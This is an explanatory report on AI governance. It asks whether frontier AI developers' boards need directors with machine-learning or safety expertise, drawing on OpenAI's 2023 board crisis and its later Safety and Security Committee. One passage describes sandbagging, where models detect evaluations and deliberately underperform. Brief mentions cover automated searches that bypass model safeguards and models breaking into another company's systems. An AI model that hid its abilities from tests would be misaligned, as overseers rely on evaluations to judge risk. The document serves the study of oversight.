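# Technical AI and Safety Expertise on the Boards of Frontier AI Developers

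## What the boards of AI companies must judge

A company's board of directors holds final legal authority over it and chooses the people who run it day to day. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their boards also oversee decisions about whether to train a stronger model, whether to release it, and what to do when a model misbehaves. These decisions could affect people who never buy the product.

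Most of the evidence behind these decisions is technical, and much of it is hard to interpret even for people in the field. Does a frontier developer therefore need expert directors, meaning board members with research-level knowledge of machine learning or AI safety, or can capable generalists do the job with good advice? The answer depends on what the board has to judge and on the information available to it.

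### Duties, hours and sources of information

*When Directors Need Direction* (Larcker, Miles and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard duties of directors: they select and evaluate the chief executive, approve strategic decisions, make sure the company manages its risks, and advise management. Much of their influence in the other duties comes from their power to replace the chief executive.

Frontier developers' safety frameworks, published policies that link dangerous capability levels to required safeguards, give boards some further duties. How much these policies leave to the board varies by company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust,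 whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The board also approves changes to the policy. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a staff group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

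These two companies are ahead of most. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers and found board-level risk oversight at only three. OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored 90% on that criterion, and Anthropic scored 25% under an earlier version of its policy. Even where the board has a role, directors mostly review a judgment that someone else has already made.

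Directors make these judgments part-time. Sikora (2025), in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, reports that independent directors in the United States now spend more than 300 hours a year on a board, up from less than 250 a decade ago. A survey by Spencer Stuart, an executive search firm, found an average of 321 hours for public companies but only 150 for private ones. Three hundred hours a year is about six hours a week, and it has to cover the accounts, executive pay and travel to meetings as well as risk. Directors of a frontier developer may well spend more time than average, but Sikora points out that a director who spends too much time at a company starts to look less independent of it.

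Directors cannot run experiments on a model in six hours a week, so they depend on what executives tell them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives do the work and have the information, and they may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

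Larcker and colleagues surveyed 79 directors, and 86% said they took work questions to friends and acquaintances, usually a circle of three to five. These friends can probably help with a question about strategy. They can help much less with an unreleased model, because a director can't share confidential test results with them and few of them could interpret the results anyway. Access to information seems to matter for boards in general. Independent directors can improve a company's performance if they have easy access to information about it, according to the management magazine strategy+business's summary of a 2008 paper by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas.

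### The claims that reach the boardroom

Much of what management brings to a frontier developer's board is based on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. They often target dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers have to draw these abilities out by trying different prompts, giving the model tools, letting it make many attempts, or training it further on the task. This work is called elicitation, and when testers do it badly, the model looks less capable than it is.

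Before a release, management may claim that the model is below a danger threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No single test score is enough to determine whether a model can do that. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs evaluations as proxies for the danger, adds evidence such as expert attempts to break the model, and then reaches what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Directors receive this judgment but can't recompute it as they could a balance sheet.

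OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

A company can still release a model like that if its safeguards are good enough, so the board will also hear that the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several kinds: sealed-off computing environments for models under research, close monitoring of models used inside the company, and protections against misuse after release. There is little public evidence that such measures are enough. Stelling and colleagues looked for proof that each company's safeguards against misuse met the standard the company had set, and no company scored above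 25%.

When something goes wrong, management will want to report that it has contained the incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cited a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign of growing risk. In such cases, OpenAI's procedure is to establish the root cause, scope and impact. Whether an incident has been contained depends mostly on its scope, and management holds the logs that would establish that scope.

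Boards must also judge forecasts, such as the claim that a dangerous capability is still months away. These forecasts set the schedule for safeguards, which must be ready by the time the capability arrives. They are easy to get wrong because, as Schuett explains, particular abilities can appear abruptly even though a model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more data and computing power. (Some researchers doubt that these abrupt jumps are a basic property of larger models.) A board that meets once a quarter could also have no meeting between an early warning and its confirmation. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote of preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level, and two weeks later it announced that Astra did.

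OpenAI would like to bring such claims together in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. For now, directors are judging looser arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

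### Four kinds of knowledge

"AI expertise" covers at least four kinds of knowledge, and someone can be outstanding in one of them and not much help in another.

Machine-learning researchers who have built and trained models will have a feel for how much a test result changes when testers alter the prompt or add tools, and for whether a trend in capabilities is likely to continue. AI safety researchers study whether models do what their developers intend, and how a model might only appear to. Security specialists know how attackers break in and steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how to work out afterwards what an intruder accessed. People with a general background in technology or risk management know how problems in large organisations arise from who checks whose work, who gains from a favourable result, and which bad news never reaches senior managers.

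Only the first two backgrounds make someone an expert director in the sense used here, but all four bear on the claims above.

| Claim | Machine-learning research | AI safety research | Security | General technology or risk management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model is below a danger threshold | Did the testers bring out its full ability? | Could the model be hiding an ability? | Are the hacking tests realistic? | Who set the threshold, and when? |
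| The safeguards work | Can someone train them away? | Do they hold if the model works against them? | How long did skilled attackers need to get past them? | Who keeps testing them after release? |
| The incident is contained | Do other models share the fault? | Was it a fluke or a tendency? | What did the model or intruder reach, and do the logs prove it? | Who knew, and when did they tell the board? |
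| The capability is months away | Does the trend support the date? | Will methods of control be ready? | Will defences be ready? | How good were earlier forecasts? |

The best argument for generalists is that the last column has an entry in every row, so a person who has overseen risk at a bank can contribute to every one of these discussions. But the questions in that column are about process, and a careful process can still produce a wrong answer. Security knowledge matters most after an incident, and expertise in machine-learning research matters most for a forecast.

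Ordinary boards probably have the expertise for the last column but little for the others. Sikora found that among directors of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US public companies, the share whose biographies mention technology skills has risen by only a few percentage points in recent years. Leadership and finance remain the most common skills.

### An invented example: 50 trials and no successes

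In a hypothetical case, management tests a new model on a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended practice network. The model fails in all 50 trials. In its paper for the board, management concludes that the model is safe.

Call the model's true success rate on this test p. If the trials are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. To find the highest success rate that the result can't reasonably rule out, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

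(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would still fail all 50 trials in about one of every 20 tests, so 5.8% is the 95% upper bound. After n trials without a success, the bound is roughly 3/n, which is easy to work out without a calculator. This holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Here the shortcut gives 3/50, or 6%.

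The true rate may be zero, but 50 trials can't distinguish zero from about one in 17. At that rate, an attacker who can try 12 times has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Management would need about 300 trials without a success to bring the bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

Even the 6% upper bound is too low if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the team ran ten different tasks five times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing each time it repeats a task. Then the team has closer to ten pieces of evidence than 50, and the upper bound is about 26%.

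This arithmetic applies only to the model as the team tested it, with particular prompts, tools and time limits. If the elicitation was weak, the bound applies to a weaker system than the one an attacker will build, and more trials of the same sort won't help. OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. So the 6% is an upper bound on the success rate in the test, not on the model's abilities, and it's easy to confuse the two in a board paper.

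The bound also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, but a model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation, which researchers call "sandbagging". Schuett notes that tests that look only at behaviour would become unreliable if models learned to do this. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may increasingly be able "to detect and manipulate testing". On OpenAI's three-tier scale for loss-of-control risk, even the examples for the lowest tier include a model that can recognise an evaluation if prompted and may subtly underperform when instructed.

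If the model was performing as well as it could, the 50 failures suggest that it probably succeeds less than 6% of the time with these prompts and tools. Concluding that it is safe requires much more argument, most of it not statistical.

### Which questions need a specialist

An informed generalist can ask a lot of useful questions about the invented case and can also judge the answers:

- How many trials did the team run, and what success rate could it have missed?
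- Did the team fix the pass mark before it saw the results?
- Did the people who built the model also run the tests? (Schuett warns that developers with strong incentives to launch may play down worrying results, consciously or not.)
- Which dangerous abilities did nobody test, and why?
- Who inside the company disagreed, and can the directors read what they wrote? (Under Anthropic's policy the internal feedback goes to the board along with the risk report.)

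A generalist can ask the following questions just as easily, but it takes a specialist to tell a good answer from a bad one:

- How close did the elicitation come to what a skilled and well-funded attacker would manage?
- Did the model show signs of recognising the test, and would the team's methods have caught them?
- Does failure on a practice network tell us much about real networks?
- How much could better tools add to the model's abilities in the six months after release?

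A team can say "We used state-of-the-art methods" for elicitation whether it spent two months on the problem or an afternoon. A generalist should press for the number of hours and a list of methods, but will still have little idea whether they were enough. Companies' published policies offer little to compare against. Stelling and colleagues scored how well each of 12 companies' frameworks justified its elicitation methods, and OpenAI got 90% while five companies got zero.

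Items can move from one list to the other. *Board Oversight of AI*, by the corporate lawyers Gesser, Juergens and colleagues, recommends baseline AI literacy for all directors and describes both benefits and drawbacks of having a designated AI expert. A director can learn the 3/n rule in a few minutes, but learning to recognize good elicitation takes years of working with models. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, but those experts can still be wrong.

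### Knowledge, information, and the power to act

Suppose the model in the invented case goes on sale and someone uses it to break into a hospital's network. The directors may have had the full test report but not realized how little 50 trials could rule out. In that case they lacked knowledge, and an expert director would probably have caught the mistake.

Alternatively, the board paper may have left out the number of trials, or management may never have mentioned the test. In either case, the directors lacked information. An expert might have known what to ask for, but would otherwise have known no more than the other directors.

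The directors may also have understood the problem, but the release went ahead because company policy left the decision to the chief executive, or because the directors didn't want the fight that overruling the chief executive would cause. Research-level knowledge of machine learning does very little to solve either problem.

A board may lack knowledge, information, or the power and will to act. In practice these problems overlap, since a board that doesn't understand a test is also less likely to notice what is missing from the report on it. But they need different remedies, and adding an expert director mainly helps with a lack of knowledge. So for each case, starting with OpenAI's board in 2023, we need to ask which of these the board lacked.

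## OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023, a six-person board oversaw both the OpenAI nonprofit and the for-profit business it controlled. On November 17 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after huge pressure from investors and what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an "unprecedented employee revolt." Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

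This dispute left much more public evidence than boardroom disputes usually do. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a rival company, sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. Lawyers in the case, Musk v. Altman, questioned former directors and executives under oath. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his board, which Altman denies trying to do.

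### Who sat on the board

Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, was one of the world's best-known machine-learning researchers. He testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, was a software engineer. Sam Altman had a background in start-ups and investing.

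The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo had founded the question-and-answer site Quora and had his own AI start-up, Poe (Fortune, 2023). Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *Helen Toner at TED2024* (2024) gives her title as director of strategy and foundational research grants. Tasha McCauley had been on the board since November 2018. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes her as a tech entrepreneur and AI educator.

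Three more directors had left earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist and co-founder of LinkedIn; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that Zilis had worked at IBM and then launched Bloomberg Beta, where she focused on AI investments. The departures changed the balance of votes on the board but did not reduce its research-level knowledge, because none of the three was a machine-learning researcher.

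The board did not fill its vacant seats. In a comment that Willison (2023) reposted during the crisis, the essayist Gwern argued that the directors couldn't agree on replacements because everyone knew the new members would decide who controlled the board. This is an outsider's inference, but if it is right, both sides would have judged even a brilliant researcher by how they expected that person to vote.

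Sutskever was therefore the only director who was clearly an expert, and he reported to the CEO, whom the board was supposed to supervise. Whether Toner counts as an expert is debatable. Her field, AI policy, overlaps with safety research, but people in policy mostly study how companies and governments should handle the technology, and few train or test models. In Sutskever's deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he had viewed Toner and McCauley as experts in AI safety. His own lawyer objected, the lawyers argued about relevance, and Sutskever never answered the question.

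Toner had connections in the field as well as knowledge of it. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work long associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's lawyer went through these links with Sutskever one by one. In October 2023 Toner also published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. A director who studies AI companies for a living will sometimes publish things her own company dislikes. This is awkward, but it is also some evidence that she doesn't defer to management.

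### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its outside directors first. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2024). She repeated this in her deposition, adding that she hadn't been surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed. According to Robertson and colleagues, she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

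Zilis, then still a director, testified that the entire board voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. This was the first worry about Altman that she raised inside the company. She was hardly a neutral witness, since Musk's lawyers called her and represented her. But she had sent Altman a message of support after he was fired, and her account matches Toner's on this point.

In 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who became directors when Altman returned, replied for the new board that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. Their account implies that there was little to report about the release.

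An outside director with a background in machine learning probably wouldn't have learned of ChatGPT's launch any sooner. Such a person could have tried GPT-3.5 and told the others roughly what a chat version would be able to do, and might well have agreed with Taylor and Summers that the new product added little danger, but couldn't have assessed a launch they hadn't heard about. Three directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were running the company and presumably knew the launch was coming, but the information didn't reach the rest of the board.

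### What the directors heard about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, which was a committee that reviewed new models and features before release, not a board of directors. The outside directors weren't going to test GPT-4 themselves, so they needed to know what this committee had approved.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The India deployment was one of the red flags that led to his firing, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report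 from May 2026.

Toner caught the discrepancy about the enhancements although she was not a machine-learning researcher. Checking a chief executive's account of what a committee approved requires access to the committee's decisions, but no technical knowledge. An expert could then have helped determine whether the two unapproved enhancements were dangerous.

The India test is harder to classify. A director couldn't have worked out from technical expertise alone that another company was trying out a model in India. A researcher with friends among OpenAI's engineers might have heard about it, which is a reason to recruit directors from the field, but a well-liked generalist who spent time in the office could have had the same contacts.

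A third dispute, over GPT-4 Turbo, is the most informative because it shows what Sutskever, the board's one expert director, knew. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided the new model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, and concluded that Altman's statement was false. Futurism's *Under Oath* also reported this testimony. Sutskever included the episode in a memo for the outside directors.

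Two years later, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said he didn't know, nor did he know whether Altman had supported or opposed one. He had taken his earlier belief from Murati without speaking to Kwon, and he said of it, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." Sutskever was a director, the chief scientist and a leading machine learning researcher, yet he couldn't say whether his own company's model had passed through its safety committee. More technical expertise wouldn't have helped him, though asking Kwon might have.

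David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a related point at the trial. He was an expert witness for Musk, paid $1,500 an hour, and gave opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume. Schizer said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled people about whether it needed one, a board couldn't accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. According to The Mendocino Voice, OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to in order to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He seems to be right about a skipped review or a false report, but his argument doesn't cover a review that the committee carried out badly.

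### Whether the safety processes worked

An expert would have been most useful to the board in assessing OpenAI's safety processes. Toner has complained that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about these processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they were working, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. In her deposition, she said there is no clear-cut way to test AI models for safety because making them is "more like alchemy than chemistry". She also said the deployment safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

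Even if Altman had given the outside directors a complete and accurate file on GPT-4, they would have had to judge whether the testers had uncovered what the model could do, at a time when the field had few settled methods for doing so. Toner knew the policy debates and D'Angelo knew software, but neither had a background in running such tests. An outside researcher reading the raw results might have seen in 2022 that the methods were slapdash, and would have had a better idea of what to ask for instead. Experts are also more likely to want the raw results, which gives them some protection against a rosy summary.

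It is hard to say how much difference this would have made. Sutskever could have judged the tests as well as anyone, but in his deposition he described only infrequent contact with Toner and McCauley during 2023. Nothing in the public testimony suggests that he told them how good he thought the reviews were. Murati could have judged them too, but she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

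Altman disputes the general charge. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" with the board and, Wang reports, said "I was not trying to deceive the board." After Toner's podcast interview, OpenAI said it was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. Their experience is relevant, but it is weaker evidence of how he had treated the old board, because he had just returned after being fired over his candour and had every reason to be careful with the new one.

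### Sutskever's memos

Toner said the process that ended in the firing began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. The outside directors then asked him for a memo; he thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to them, using a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He also wrote a second memo, which criticised Brockman.

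On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. The sections that lawyers went through in the deposition had similar headings, about pitting people against each other and retaliating against Murati for her feedback. One of these sections dealt with the disputed safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but none analysed a model's abilities or criticised a test. Although Sutskever was the board's technical insider, his memo mostly gave the outside directors an insider's view of management, much of which required no technical expertise.

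It also came late. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Asked what he had been waiting for, he said, "That the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam." The departures earlier in 2023 produced that majority. He might have confided earlier in an outside researcher on the board, as one scientist to another, but the reason he gave for waiting was the number of votes. He didn't suggest that the other directors would have failed to understand him.

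Relying on one insider also left the outside directors with the gaps in his evidence. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people his memo named as witnesses, and when the lawyer asked why, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested that the directors talk to two senior colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but didn't know whether they had. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

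Sutskever's standing as a scientist did not keep him from reversing his decision to remove Altman. Within days he signed a petition to reinstate Altman, and he later voted for Altman's return. He testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, but said he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. Whatever their technical expertise, directors who work for a company, own part of it and have close colleagues throughout it are in a difficult position to oppose its chief executive.

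### What the independent review found

After Altman's return, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's technology development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal.

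The old board's members mostly agree that trust was the issue. Toner rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened them, and blamed a pattern of dishonesty. McCauley testified about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. Some of the complaints had nothing to do with AI at all, such as the directors' surprise at learning that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. (Altman said he didn't benefit from it.)

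There are reasons to be cautious about the finding. The public has only OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's report, and Zilis testified that her greatest concern was her sense that the firm hadn't told the public what really happened. The finding is also narrower than it sounds. Sutskever told the court he was concerned that Altman's behaviour wasn't conducive to a safe environment for developing AI, and McCauley said her doubts about the board's oversight grew at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. They seem to have worried that they couldn't rely on Altman's word when a dangerous model did come along, which is a safety concern even if no particular product prompted it.

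Still, the finding weakens the claim that the board failed because it lacked expertise. Neither the review's summary nor the reported testimony includes an example of the directors making a wrong decision because they misread technical evidence. The former directors describe evidence that reached them late, in a false version, or not at all.

A defender of the claim could reply that the directors lacked a safety concern because they couldn't evaluate the models. Directors in that position will end up evaluating the person who describes the models to them, so every problem will look to them like a problem of trust. I think this deserves some weight, particularly given how little the outside directors could tell about the quality of the safety reviews. But Sutskever could evaluate the models, and he had the same complaint as the others.

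The case is also a weak test of how much expertise helps a board that gets good information. OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 weren't reading detailed evidence on whether a model could break into well-defended networks, as the company's directors would need to do for Astra three years later. An expert might have been very valuable to a board reading that kind of evidence.

### Inexperienced in what?

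Critics in November 2023 often said that the outside directors lacked the skill or experience to handle the situation. Investors, founders and many employees condemned both the decision and the way the board had carried it out. Sutskever later said the process was rushed "because the board was inexperienced", and when a lawyer asked what it was inexperienced in, he answered "In board matters."

WilmerHale found that the board acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. It also found that the board expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and didn't anticipate that it would destabilise the company. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, within days wanted him back. According to Robertson and colleagues, she testified that the board "had not followed a process that could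 be trusted".

These failures came from a lack of corporate experience. A director who had been through a contested dismissal would probably have interviewed the witnesses named in the memo, asked lawyers to test its claims, and worked out beforehand what Microsoft and the staff would do. Microsoft had contingency plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI employees, so the board's legal power to fire him was much weaker than it looked. Research-level knowledge of machine learning doesn't prepare anyone to foresee this. Sutskever had worked alongside these employees for years and hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way".

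The label doesn't fit every director equally well, since D'Angelo had founded a company and McCauley had been on this board for five years. The directors also had a reason to act quickly, because Sutskever believed that if Altman found out about their discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman for the same reason. If he was right, a slow and open inquiry might have ended with the directors losing their seats. Toner and McCauley have stood by the dismissal, and in an essay for The Economist they cited the board's duty to "provide independent oversight", according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). But the need for secrecy ended once the board had fired Altman, and the directors still told the public little beyond the line about candour.

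OpenAI later recruited directors with experience of running large organisations, which dealt with the complaint about board matters. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company until the end of 2024, testified that the new directors didn't have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they had replaced.

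## OpenAI's rebuilt board and its Safety and Security Committee

Campbell's description fits the directors who joined OpenAI's board in the first months after the crisis. When Altman returned in November 2023, the company settled on a board of Adam D'Angelo, who kept his seat; Bret Taylor, who became chair; and Larry Summers. Taylor is a software engineer who had been co-chief executive of Salesforce and had chaired Twitter's board when it sold the company to Musk. Summers is an economist and a former US Treasury secretary. Both were experienced in board matters, but neither had done research in machine learning.

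### Appointments since the crisis

In March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review, Altman regained his seat and three more outsiders joined the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, followed in June. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined on August 8, 2024, as the rebuilt board's first machine-learning researcher.

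| Date | Change | Background of new directors | Expert directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Taylor and Summers join D'Angelo | Software and corporate leadership; economics | 0 of 3 |
| March 2024 | Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo join; Altman returns | Medicine and philanthropy; law; consumer technology | 0 of 7 |
| June 2024 | Nakasone joins | Intelligence and cybersecurity | 0 of 8 |
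| August 2024 | Kolter joins | Machine-learning and AI safety research | 1 of 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Infrastructure investment | 1 of 10 |
| By November 2025 | Simo and Summers leave | | 1 of 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | Banking | 1 of 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | AI safety research | 2 of 11 |

After Sutskever lost his seat in November 2023, the board had no machine-learning researcher for about eight and a half months. None of the outside directors in 2023 had that background either. This left no director who could assess OpenAI's decisions as a researcher would during a busy period. In May 2024 alone, the company released GPT-4o, announced that it had begun training its next frontier model, and dissolved the "superalignment" team that had worked on controlling future AI systems.

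For the next 25 months Kolter was the only expert director, so no other director could check his technical judgment. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had filled two open board seats with the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY. The same day, it disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

### Kolter's research and his business ties

Kolter heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. According to OpenAI (2024), he developed the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, which means that small changes to an input provably can't change the model's answer. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search can find text that bypasses a language model's safeguards.

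Kolter has spent years finding out how safeguards fail, and he would know how much effort a serious attacker puts in before giving up. That is close to ideal preparation for evaluating claims made to the board that safeguards work. It less obviously prepares him to forecast when a capability will arrive, or to reconstruct what an intruder did inside a network. Nakasone's background is probably more useful for that.

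Kolter has long-standing ties to industry. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* lists a past job as chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai and two roles he held when he joined the board, as chief expert at the German engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser at Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up. OpenAI's announcement gave the same list. A later biography, Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, adds that he co-founded Gray Swan.

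Founders normally own shares, so the difference matters. AI developers are natural customers for a company like Gray Swan, so Kolter has a reason to stay on good terms with them. He also has a reason to want them to take security seriously, which might make him stricter. His tie to Bosch seems to have little to do with the board's decisions.

Other directors have more direct interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, counted six of the ten directors in September 2026 as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Poe is a major OpenAI customer, Vélez and Vince lead companies that are also customers, and Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman holds stakes in OpenAI's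 partners and suppliers. The lawyers, who are critical of OpenAI, did not include Kolter, the board's only expert, among the six.

### How the committee got its power

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its initial members were four directors (Taylor, who chaired it, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman) and five senior employees who led the company's work on preparedness, safety systems, alignment, security and research (OpenAI, 2024). Its first task was to evaluate and improve OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days.

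Six of these nine people worked for OpenAI, including Altman, the chief executive, whose decisions the committee would review. The committee had plenty of technical expertise, but all of its machine-learning researchers ultimately answered to Altman, much as Sutskever had in 2023. Nakasone joined the committee in June and Kolter in August, when Altman was still a member.

The 90 days ended with a much better design. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that OpenAI turned the SSC into what it called an independent "Board oversight committee" in September 2024, with the authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns. Kolter became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee can hold back a release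 until the concerns are resolved.

The new committee's members covered all four kinds of knowledge relevant to a safety claim. Kolter knew machine learning and AI safety, Nakasone knew security, and D'Angelo and Seligman had run or advised large organisations. But the committee relied on Kolter alone for two of the four, and all its members still sat on a board with Altman.

### The agreement with California

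In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, subject to conditions. California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and five of its clauses set out most of what the Safety and Security Committee is and can do.

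- **Clause 8** covers motives. On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the members of the committee may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
- **Clause 9** keeps the committee inside the nonprofit. It oversees safety and security processes in both the development and the deployment of models, and a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
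- **Clause 10** concerns the chair, who may not be a director of the company but may attend all meetings of its board and committees. The chair receives whatever information that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about safety and security.
- **Clause 11** lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
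- **Clause 14** required at least one more director, besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year.

Delaware obtained parallel commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the Safety and Security Committee as "a critical decision maker" on safety and security for the whole enterprise.

Clause 11 makes expertise more valuable to the committee because it lets directors stop a model that has passed its tests. To do that, someone has to argue that the thresholds are wrong or that the tests missed something, and keep arguing it against the people who built the model. If directors could object only when management had broken its own rules, a careful lawyer could do most of the work by comparing the test report with the policy. A halt could cost OpenAI a great deal of money, and although directors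 must ignore that under Clause 8, they would still want to hear good technical reasons before ordering one.

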